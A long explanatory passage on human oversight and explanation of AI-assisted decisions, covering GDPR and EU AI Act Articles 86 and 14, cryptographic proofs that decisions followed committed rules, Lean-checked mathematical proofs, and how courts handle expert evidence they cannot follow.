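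A person may not be needed to notice such circumstances, either. A language model can read a driver's letter about his child and recommend an exception. In the road closure example, the reviewer had an advantage because the system recorded only the detour, and a company could remove much of that advantage by letting drivers explain themselves to the software. A company could still want a human to decide whether to set its rule aside, because somebody has to answer for the exception, but that responsibility would not make the reviewer any better at spotting errors.

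Human review also leaves one kind of complaint without a good answer. A driver may accept the facts and not ask for leniency, but argue that the system was wrong to classify his pattern of trips as fraud. If the system is better than any reviewer at recognising fraud, and nobody can explain why it flagged the pattern, the reviewer can look for further evidence but cannot tell him whether the inference was sound.

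Another proposal is to review a sample of cases thoroughly instead of reviewing all of them quickly. In the example of 1,000 cases with 20 errors, fully investigating 50 randomly chosen cases would find one error on average, and more than a third of the time it would find none. Over tens of thousands of decisions, though, samples would show how often the system makes errors and whether it makes more of them for some groups than others, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time can hardly notice.

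The GDPR gives each person the right to human intervention, and sampling doesn't help people whose cases aren't picked, so it can only supplement individual review. A platform can also use sampling to test its reviewers. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to check whether screeners are paying attention, and a platform could similarly give its reviewers files with known errors. That would provide the evidence Green wanted. If reviewers approve most of the faulty files, the platform has little basis for telling a driver that a person has properly considered his case.

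## The EU AI Act's explanation right and human oversight duty

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so it stops applying when a company gives its reviewers enough time and authority to change results. The people affected then lose the right to an explanation that comes with that article. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that mostly sets safety requirements for AI products, partly makes up for this loss. Its Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions in which AI played a part, and its Article 14 requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

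### Who can ask, and about which decisions

The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation using the system. A rejected job applicant would therefore ask the employer for an explanation, not the provider that developed the software. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives her this right if the employer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

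Annex III covers hiring and dismissal, school admissions and exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits, the pricing of life and health insurance, emergency calls, and parts of policing, migration and justice. Article 86 excludes only one Annex III category, the safety components of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The European Parliament added the right late in the negotiations. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, lawmakers deliberately made it wider than Article 22 to cover cases in which a person really takes part but relies on the machine's answer. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use that is likely, by its nature, to influence the result substantially.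 They also think the right has lost much of its importance, because the EU court's SCHUFA ruling later extended Article 22 to credit scores on which another company draws strongly.

In other respects Article 86 is narrower than the GDPR. It covers only AI, and only the uses listed in Annex III. A rule that staff wrote by hand, such as suspending every driver whose rating falls below 4.5, does not normally count as AI under the Act. Article 86 also gives no right to human review or to contest the result, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In their Danish law thesis, *Den registreredes rettigheder ved fuldautomatiserede afgørelser efter GDPR artikel 22*, Sønderborg and Bredkjær (2026) conclude that when a decision falls under both laws, Article 86 adds only what the GDPR does not already require.

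A provider can keep its system out of the high-risk category if the system does not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a deployer cannot rely on the same exception. An employer that says it used a high-risk hiring system only for a minor task would have to explain that task.

### Less than an explanation of the model

Article 86 requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR, it does not mention the system's logic.

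The system's role covers which documents it read, what it produced, who saw the result and what they were free to do with it. These are facts about how the organisation works, so an employer can report them accurately even if nobody understands the model, and an authority can check the report against the employer's records. Wendehorst and Dorffner regard this as the main thing Article 86 adds to existing law.

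The main elements of the decision are harder to identify. The employer makes the decision, so on a literal reading it must state the result and the facts and criteria it relied on. A manager who weighed an applicant's experience herself can do that. If she just took the ten highest-ranked names, the ranking was the main element, and an applicant who learns only this has nothing to dispute. Under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so a court would probably also require the main factors behind the ranking. The employer would then need SHAP weights or counterfactual explanations, which have the same weaknesses here as when a lender uses them to explain an opaque model.

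The employer also depends on what the provider knows about the system. Sovrano and colleagues describe three layers of explanation in the Act. First, the provider documents the system's design, logic and performance. Second, it gives deployers instructions that include guidance on interpreting the output. Third, the deployer, in this case the employer, explains decisions to the people affected. If the provider cannot explain why its model ranks some applicants above others, the employer is unlikely to be able to explain it either.

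In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, the bioethicist Peter Douglas (2025) argues that after-the-fact explanations only approximate what a complex model did, so a right to explanation is feasible only when people can follow the model itself. He would restrict fully automated decisions to models of that kind. His argument is a good reason not to present an approximation as the main element of a decision, but it does not affect the account of the system's role, which needs no approximation. Article 86 can therefore work with opaque models if a person made a real decision and can give reasons for it. It works worst when the model decided alone, and those cases usually fall under the GDPR, which has a stricter requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

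### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly addressed to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, through features built into the system, measures the deployer carries out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Most do not require understanding the model's reasoning.

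Stopping the system is the simplest oversight power to exercise under Article 14. A recruiter can switch off a program that ranks applicants and go back to reading the applications herself, however little she knows about the program. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. This too requires only authority and a working button, but doing it well requires more, because a reviewer who overrides a more accurate system whenever she disagrees with it will add errors. Article 14 does not specify when she should override the system.

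Overseers must understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies. They need test results for this more than insight into the model. A recruiter can know that a program is unreliable with translated CVs without knowing why, and she can notice that the share of women on her shortlists fell from 45% to 20% after an update. But if a system that usually outperforms her gives one surprising answer, she often cannot tell whether it malfunctioned or the answer reflects something she missed.

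The duty to enable overseers to "correctly interpret" the output could require that they understand what a score means, or also why the system gave it. A score of 71 might mean that 71% of earlier applicants with this score passed their probation, or that the applicant did better than 71% of the others. A recruiter has to know which, and the provider can tell her in one sentence. But if she also has to know why this applicant got 71, nobody can correctly interpret the score of an opaque model. The text refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", which suggests that lawmakers did not expect providers to supply tools that don't exist. However, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and a strict court could decide that an opaque model fails this test.

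The remaining item is awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, for example with an on-screen warning, but the employer decides how long a recruiter has for each application. People can be aware of the bias however good the system is, but awareness is weak protection, as shown by the trained doctors who followed errors deliberately placed in ChatGPT's advice. If a system is right 98% of the time, a general warning to be sceptical could even make a recruiter less accurate, because she would not know which 2% to doubt.

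An overseer could have all five abilities and still miss nearly every error. Article 14 also requires that oversight be effective and aim to prevent or minimise risks, so giving overseers these abilities may not be enough for a provider to comply.

### Two people to confirm a face

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in camera footage with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

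Having two people check each match can be worthwhile even if the program recognises faces better than they do. Suppose the program reports 1,000 matches, of which 980 are right and 20 are wrong. Each checker independently accepts 20% of the wrong matches and rejects 10% of the right ones. Both accept a wrong match only 4% of the time, so together they wrongly accept about one of the 20. But at least one of them rejects 19% of the right matches, or about 186. The check therefore raises the total number of errors from 20 to about 187, but cuts the number of people wrongly identified from 20 to about one.

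Lawmakers can reasonably prefer that result. A wrong match may lead to the arrest of an innocent person, while a rejected match may only mean that investigators need other evidence. The checkers do not need to know how the program compares faces, because they can compare the pictures themselves. But their mistakes will be somewhat related, since a strong resemblance is likely to fool both. In the worst case, the second checker would catch none of the wrong matches the first missed, and four of the 20 would get through.

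The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match is most likely to lead to someone losing their freedom in these areas.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections contain the human oversight duty and most other duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

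The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Chapter IX among the exceptions, so people have formally had the right to an explanation since then.

People who want an explanation under the AI Act probably have to wait. The right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. A court might get around this by relying on the list in Annex III before Article 6 applies. Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before Chapter III's starting date, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. Without such a change, the exemption would cover every hiring system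 in use today.

The article says that "this Regulation" applies to operators of older systems only after a significant change, and Article 86 is part of the regulation. An applicant could argue that the exemption covers only product requirements, since the recital explaining it discusses what providers must do to keep selling a system. If the article's wording prevails, some employers still using an old system will owe no explanation even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. A hiring product that moves to a new frontier model every few months will probably lose the exemption much sooner than an older one that stays unchanged.

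The Omnibus cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Without one, it must work out for itself what effective oversight involves. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, but the amended list of guidelines does not mention Article 86. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's draft guidelines from around the time of the Omnibus instead cover which systems are high-risk and the Act's transparency duties. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has produced its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

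Enforcement will be difficult even once the right applies. Deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, but this duty also starts in December 2027. Without such a notice, few applicants will know that there is an explanation to request. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that if there are objective signs that an organisation used such a system, such as how common these systems are in its sector, it should have to give some account of how it reached its decision.

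The Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to give that notice. It sets none for breaching Article 86 and leaves the penalty to each member state. A person could also sue for damages. In Austria, a refused borrower would have to show that the lender broke Article 86, that this stopped her from challenging the refusal, and that the challenge would have succeeded. She would struggle to prove the last point without the lender's explanation.

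### An applicant in 41st place

Suppose 400 people apply for a job planning deliveries. A frontier model scores each application out of 100. A recruiter reads the 60 with the highest scores, sees each score as she reads, and invites eight people to an interview. The applicant in 41st place asks why she was not one of them. Since the recruiter properly considered her application, Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply. Under Article 86, the employer might answer:

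> An AI system scored all 400 applications against the requirements in our advertisement. A recruiter read the 60 with the highest scores and could see the scores. Yours was 71, which put you in 41st place. The recruiter decided not to invite you, mainly because your CV shows one year of experience in planning deliveries and the people she invited have at least three. We cannot say exactly how the system arrived at your score.

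Article 86 probably allows the last sentence, because the recruiter had reasons of her own. The letter helps the applicant find some factual errors, such as the recruiter overlooking three of her four years of experience. But the letter doesn't list what the model took from her CV, so it would not reveal that the model had misread her qualifications. To find that out, she would have to use the GDPR's general right to see her data.

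She can also contest the recruiter's grounds, for instance by pointing out that the advertisement did not ask for three years' experience. But the letter may be true and still omit the main reason for her rejection. The model might have lowered her score for a period of part-time work, and the recruiter, seeing a middling score, might have looked for a weakness and found her short experience. The employer could investigate this without understanding the model, by hiding the scores from recruiters for some vacancies. If recruiters invite applicants from across the list when they can't see the scores, but almost only from the top 15 when they can, then the scores influence whom they invite as well as which applications they read. An honest account of the system's role would have to include that influence.

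The letter is only partly useful as advice on getting a different result. Two more years of experience would answer the recruiter's objection, but the applicant does not know what would raise her score. There is also no fixed score that would have been enough, because her rank depends on who else applies, and the same CV might come tenth next month.

She does at least receive reasons from a person who held them and can answer for them. But the letter to the applicant in 212th place could say only that the system ranked her too low for anyone to read her application. She learns nothing about her CV from this, but she does learn that no person took part in rejecting her, so the decision was probably solely automated. She can then use the GDPR to demand that somebody read her application.

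## Cryptographic proof that a decision followed the rules

The applicant in 212th place learns only that an AI system ranked her too low for anyone to read her application. She has to take the employer's word that the same system scored all 400 applications the same way, and that nobody moved a friend up the list afterwards. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for organisations to prove such claims while keeping their software secret.

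"Accountable Algorithms" argues that decision-makers should show procedural regularity, meaning that they fixed their rules in advance and applied them to everyone alike. Publishing the source code would not show this, because few people can read code, and even an expert could not tell whether the organisation had used that code in a particular case. Tax cheats could also study the published code to avoid an audit.

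### A visa lottery with sealed envelopes

Every year the US State Department holds a lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas. As Kroll and colleagues describe it, a computer puts the applicants from each country in random order, and those at the top win if they pass the eligibility checks. Some applicants suspect that the government picks favourites, and winners can face reprisals from people who believe they secretly helped the United States. Programming errors also led the department to announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Outsiders could not check the results even if they had the program, because it uses new random numbers each time it runs and the applications are private.

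In the redesign, the department first feeds its program P and a random key k₁ into a standard function and publishes the short result, a commitment c₁ = Com(P, k₁). Nobody can work out the program from c₁, and the department cannot find a different program and key that produce the same c₁. If a court later orders disclosure, the department hands over P and k₁, and the court recomputes c₁ to confirm that P is the original program.

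The department also commits to a secret random number s, publishing c₂ = Com(s, k₂). With s alone, the department could still cheat by trying thousands of numbers first and committing to one that makes a favoured applicant win, so it must combine s with a number r that somebody else later draws in public. Suppose both numbers lie between 0 and 99, the department has committed to 37, and the public draw gives 85. The sum is 122, and its last two digits, 22, become the seed. The program calculates the whole random order from that seed. Because every draw is equally likely, every seed is too, whatever number the department chose.

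An applicant who submitted the application x then receives her result y with a zero-knowledge proof, a file π that shows a statement to be true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the department knows a P, s, k₁ and k₂ for which:

c₁ = Com(P, k₁), c₂ = Com(s, k₂) and P(x, s, r) = y

She runs a public verification program on π, the two commitments, the public draw, her application and her result. The program accepts or rejects π. If the department had used other software or altered her result, it would have practically no chance of producing a file that passes. In a real lottery her rank also depends on the other applicants, so the department would have to commit to the full list of applications as well.

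The proof does not show that everyone on the list exists, so the department could add invented applicants and give a winning place to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues point to methods from secure electronic voting for preventing this.

### From a lottery program to a neural network

The same method works for a lender's model, because a computer can break the model down into additions and multiplications. Suppose a lender gives one point for every 5,000 of income and one for every year at the current address, takes off three for each missed payment, and approves anyone who reaches 6. An applicant has an income of 35,000, two years at her address and one missed payment. The lender's computer writes the calculation as separate lines:

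a = 1 × 7
b = 1 × 2
c = 3 × 1
score = a + b − c

Her score is 6, so the lender should approve her. To refuse her anyway, it has to enter a false value somewhere, such as a = 6. Each line's error is the difference between its two sides, and if the lender calculates honestly, every error is zero.

A verifier can test all the lines at once. After the lender has committed to its values, the verifier picks a random number t, multiplies the four errors by t, t², t³ and t⁴ respectively, and adds the results. The total is zero if every error is zero. Otherwise, it is a nonzero polynomial in t of degree at most four, so at most four values of t can make it zero. Proof systems choose t from at least billions of values, so a dishonest lender has almost no chance of passing. The lender can prove the total without revealing the individual lines, and random masking keeps the total from revealing anything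 about them. In practice, software calculates t from the commitments, so the lender cannot choose it and the applicant need not take part.

Systems for neural networks use faster versions of this check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the most common one, sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of questions. A sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Some steps, such as comparing a score with a cut-off, are awkward to write as sums and products. The prover looks these up in a fixed table and proves that every entry it used is there.

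Ordinary neural networks also round their numbers in ways that depend on the hardware and on the order of the additions. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) therefore converts a language model into a version that uses only whole numbers and gives exactly the same output on every machine. For one model with 32 billion parameters (learned settings), the converted version picks the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original 86.3% of the time. A lender would have to use the converted model for its real decisions and repeat on it any accuracy and bias tests it had run on the original.

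Language models often choose their words partly at random, which raises the same problem as the visa lottery. A lender could run the model ten times and keep the answer it preferred. *Sable* prevents this by calculating the random choices from a seed that includes a number supplied by the client.

### What the proofs cost

Kroll and colleagues warned that their methods could be inefficient for some uses, and for years proofs for neural networks took too much computation to be practical. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which reviews this history, reports that in 2021 a system called zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove how an image classifier with 15 million parameters had labelled one picture. In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to handle a language model with 13 billion parameters, and took about 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens.

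Proofs have since become much faster. The times in this table come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable:

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 s | 5–8 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.023 s | 141 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 0.009 s | 19 MB |

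The figures for Attestable come from its vendor. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, benefits from a model that uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

With *Sable*, proving a run still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. Most of the prover's work is committing to the intermediate values, which number in the hundreds of billions for a long document. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs as a product. It estimated that proofs for the most capable models would cost orders of magnitude too much to be commercially viable.

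That may be true for a chatbot that answers millions of questions an hour, but a lender can afford to spend much more on each loan decision. Solberg estimates a cost of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, which is enough for many loan files. An applicant's own computer could check the proof in about 19 seconds.

Keeping the model secret is a bigger obstacle for *Sable*. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters. A bank that refuses thousands of applicants a month would reach that number within a year, so for now the system suits models that anyone can download. FlashProve hides the model, but by default it proves only which next token is most likely and does not check random choices. That could be enough for a lender whose model answers with one word, "approve" or "refuse".

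### Proofs of fairness and of explanations

An organisation can also prove that its model has a certain property. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a credit score that would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The lender runs the committed model twice, changing only the gender entry, and proves that the two results match. The company in the Finnish loan case could not have produced such a proof, because the man would have been given credit if he had been a woman.

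*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies the fairness of a simple type of neural network and lets the public verify the certificate while the model stays secret. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) derives limits on a model's unfairness that a prover can calculate without running the model on many individual cases. Using these limits, FairZK proved a fairness property of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

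Someone still has to decide which properties make a model fair. A lender can truthfully prove that its model never reads the applicant's sex, but the model may learn much the same information from how long people stay in their jobs, because women who leave work to have children lower the average for women. Kroll and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers. If the lender decides, it can choose whichever property its model already has.

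Proofs of explanations address the problem CK faced when she could not check the credit agency's claim of "equal weighting". *ExpProof* (2025) adapts LIME, which imitates a model with a simple weighted sum, so that a company can prove it calculated the weights correctly from the model it committed to. The system is meant for cases where the company and the person have opposing interests. It would stop a lender from inventing the weights, but it would not improve LIME itself.

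Counterfactual explanations seem better suited to cryptographic proof. "If your income had been 35,000, we would have approved you" is a claim about one more run of the same model, so the lender can prove it exactly, even if nobody understands the model.

### What an applicant gains

A proof tied to an applicant's file would help her find factual errors. The information CK received contradicted the profile behind her refusal. If the agency had needed to prove the refusal, the proof would have passed only with the file the agency actually used. CK would still have had to read that file and find the mistake herself. If the file had contained another person's bankruptcy, the proof would still have passed, because the model did produce a refusal from that file.

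These proofs would also help an applicant who wants a different result next time. The lender could prove which change would have been enough. A year later, she could use its published commitment to check whether it was still using the same model, without having to take the lender's word for it. She would be protected from a change in the rules only if the lender had promised to keep them the same.

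The method helps much less when someone wants to contest the grounds for a decision. Suppose the committed model takes points off for living in a poor neighbourhood. The lender can prove that it did this to every applicant in that neighbourhood, but this only confirms the complaint without justifying the rule. Kroll and colleagues say that verified software may not be "correct, lawful, or socially acceptable".

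A rule that applies to everyone can also be written to single out one person, for example by refusing all applicants born in Linz on 3 May 1981. Committing to the program early makes this harder, but an official who already knows who will apply could still write such a rule. Kroll and colleagues describe a corrupt tax authority that guesses what certain people's returns will contain and designs its audit rule to catch them. An independent reviewer would have to examine the program before the department seals it, and might still miss the problem if the program is a neural network.

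A proof also doesn't give anyone reasons. In a lottery this hardly matters, because a losing applicant is entitled only to a fair draw, and the proof shows that she had one. A refused borrower is owed more. She would know that no clerk had singled her out, but not why the lender thinks its rule is a good one. The EU court's ruling in CK's case requires an intelligible account of the principles "actually applied". A proof could confirm that the lender applied the model it says it did, but the lender would still have to give her that account.

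### Seventeen million lines of proof

A cryptographic proof can show that a model refused an applicant, but it doesn't show that the refusal was right. In mathematics, computers can now check whether an answer is right even when no person can follow the reasoning. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

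The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they established four things:

- the library's formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it
- the code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement
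- several checking programs, written independently in different languages, accept every step

Only the first of these required people to understand any mathematics, and the statement is short. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit. Publishing it early served the same purpose as the visa lottery's commitment.

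On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted it. People have been slower to understand the proof, and Rubinstein's own readable guide to it is 265 pages long and still relies on 13 claims that it does not prove.

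Mathematicians trusted a result before anybody could explain it, because checkers could verify that each step of the proof followed from the ones before it. The checkers are far less capable than Claude and could never have found the proof. Checking each step this way avoids the problem that human reviewers of loan or suspected fraud decisions face when the system is more capable than they are.

A checked proof can still mislead if its formal statement is wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes the formal version. Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code and found that in about 38, the code does not state the paper's main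 theorem.

Programs that check proofs can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a nonsensical proof of a few lines. An extra entry in Lean's list of the proof's assumptions would have warned a careful reader, and independent checkers offer further protection. Applicants would need the same protection, through verification programs written by several organisations that do not work for lenders. Even then, most people would rely on experts. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman admits that his own belief in results checked by Lean is "basically an appeal to authority".

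### Which decisions have a precise standard

Some decisions about people have a standard of correctness nearly as precise as a theorem's. Suppose a pension scheme pays one sixtieth of final salary for each year of service. Someone who worked for 24 years and finished on 36,000 is owed 14,400 a year. However an AI system reached that figure, a short program could confirm it. Many tax bills, benefit payments and age limits work like this, at least in their simpler parts. People can dispute mainly the facts, such as whether the person worked for 24 years or 26, and no proof can settle those.

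A lender may have a precise rule for credit decisions, such as accepting everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, but nobody can observe an individual applicant's chance. Whether she repays does not show what her chance was. Over 10,000 loans, the lender can check whether about nine in ten borrowers with a predicted chance of 90% repaid. That is good evidence about the model, but it does not show that the model's prediction for her was right.

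For other decisions, the law deliberately leaves the standard open. An employer looks for the most suitable candidate, a benefits office asks whether someone made a reasonable effort to find work, and a family court asks what is best for a child. Kroll and colleagues observe that hard rules suit computers better than standards and balancing tests of this sort. They do not want the law to consist entirely of hard rules, and they think people should always be able to examine fairness after the fact.

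Lawmakers could replace some of these standards with rules that a computer can check. A platform might define fraud as taking a route at least 20% longer than necessary on five trips in a month. It could then prove that every suspension followed this rule, even if a driver took longer routes because his usual road was closed. An exception for closed roads would help him, but not a driver who took a detour because a passenger felt ill.

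Translating ordinary language into exact rules is difficult even in mathematics. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no computer program can faithfully resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text. It also finds that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's best-known results does not correspond to the written argument. Mathematicians at least try to remove ambiguity from their definitions. In family law, however, two careful judges can disagree about which parent a child should live with, and there may be no definition of the child's best interests that both would accept for deciding who was right.

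## How courts accept expert decisions they cannot follow

People have long had to live with decisions that neither they nor a judge could check, and courts have worked out conditions for accepting them. One of the best-known arguments about this arose in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), in which nine federal appeals judges on the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could make refiners reduce lead in petrol. The law let the agency act if lead from car exhausts "will endanger" public health. The evidence was unclear because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and the effect of any one source was almost impossible to isolate.

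### Two judges on leaded petrol

The court upheld the EPA's rule by five votes to four. David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both voted for it, but they disagreed about what judges should do with evidence they don't understand.

Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to weigh scientific studies. He wanted courts to focus on procedure by requiring an agency to disclose its evidence and let opponents respond. A smaller panel of the same court had earlier thrown out the agency's rule after reviewing the studies itself. Bazelon took this as a warning that judges with opposing views will each find a plausible-sounding reason to weigh the data their own way.

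Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough science to tell whether an agency's reasoning is irrational, as they already did in patent cases. Congress had given agencies wide powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. He thought approving a decision without understanding it would be a "charade", and he would have preferred no review at all to that. He also thought the panel had erred because it misunderstood how to review a decision when the science was uncertain, not because the science was too difficult for it.

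The history of the rule offers some support for Bazelon. The EPA first used an equation that predicted the lead in people's blood from the lead in the air. Manufacturers objected that it ignored how much lead people eat, which varies widely, and the agency dropped it without a judge having to spot the mistake. But the manufacturers could see the equation and employed scientists who understood it.

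The Supreme Court later rejected part of Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which stopped courts from imposing procedures, such as cross-examination, that Congress had not required of agencies. By then, according to the D.C. Bar, courts were already making agencies disclose their data and answer significant comments, largely because of Leventhal.

### A prediction about nuclear waste

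The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) describes how Bazelon faulted the commission for not letting the boards consider how uncertain that assumption was. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his court's decision in *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983). It held that judges must generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. In 2024, the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law, but that change did not cover scientific predictions.

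The Court also had reasons to defer besides the commission's expertise. The commission had disclosed that its assumption could fail, mainly if water reached the waste after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human intrusion. It used the assumption only for individual licensing decisions, and it deliberately overestimated how much radioactive material would escape before the site was sealed. Two commissioners had also published their own doubts.

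An agency that relies on an opaque model could copy most of this by limiting what it uses the model for, leaving a safety margin and publishing its staff's disagreements. Disclosing how the model might fail would be harder. The nuclear commission could name water as the danger because its scientists understood how waste escapes from salt. If an agency knows only that its model is wrong in 2% of tests, it cannot say what would make the model wrong more often.

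### Expert witnesses and surgeons

Courts face the same difficulty when opposing sides in a lawsuit call rival scientists. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed their children's birth defects on a drug for morning sickness. The lower courts had excluded the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The Supreme Court replaced that rule with a broader one. A judge should consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

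The judge examines the method and leaves the conclusion to the jury. If the evidence is admissible but weak, the other side can attack it by cross-examining the expert and calling its own expert. Chief Justice Rehnquist feared that the decision would turn judges into amateur scientists, which was also Bazelon's worry. But none of these questions requires a judge to retrace the expert's reasoning, so a court could ask all of them about an AI system. In 2025, a committee of the US federal courts proposed applying the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness.

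Medical law instead gives the choice to the person affected. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told a woman with diabetes about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby was born severely disabled. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Doctors need not teach the biology, and bombarding a patient with technical information does not meet the duty. The EU court similarly held in CK's case that disclosing a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation.

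Nadine Montgomery needed to know the risk because she could have chosen a caesarean. A benefits claimant who learns that the software wrongly refuses 3% of people can do little with that figure unless she can choose to have her claim decided another way. Informed consent is therefore a good model for what to tell people, but it justifies a decision they cannot understand only when they are free to refuse it.

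### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a secret method to predict reoffending, rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned these ratings, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

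In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using Loomis's COMPAS scores at sentencing had not violated his right to due process. Loomis could see his scores and check a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, for example that he had been arrested 12 times, but not how the program weighed them. The two sides disagreed about how it used his sex. An expert for Loomis testified that a sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

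Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test. The court did not consider this, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A score could therefore contribute to a prison sentence without passing the test that expert testimony must pass in a civil lawsuit.

Instead, the court set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report containing a score must also warn them that:

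- the company keeps its method secret
- the score describes groups of offenders and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk
- some studies suggest that it rates minority offenders too high
- nobody has yet checked its accuracy on a Wisconsin population
- its makers did not design it for sentencing

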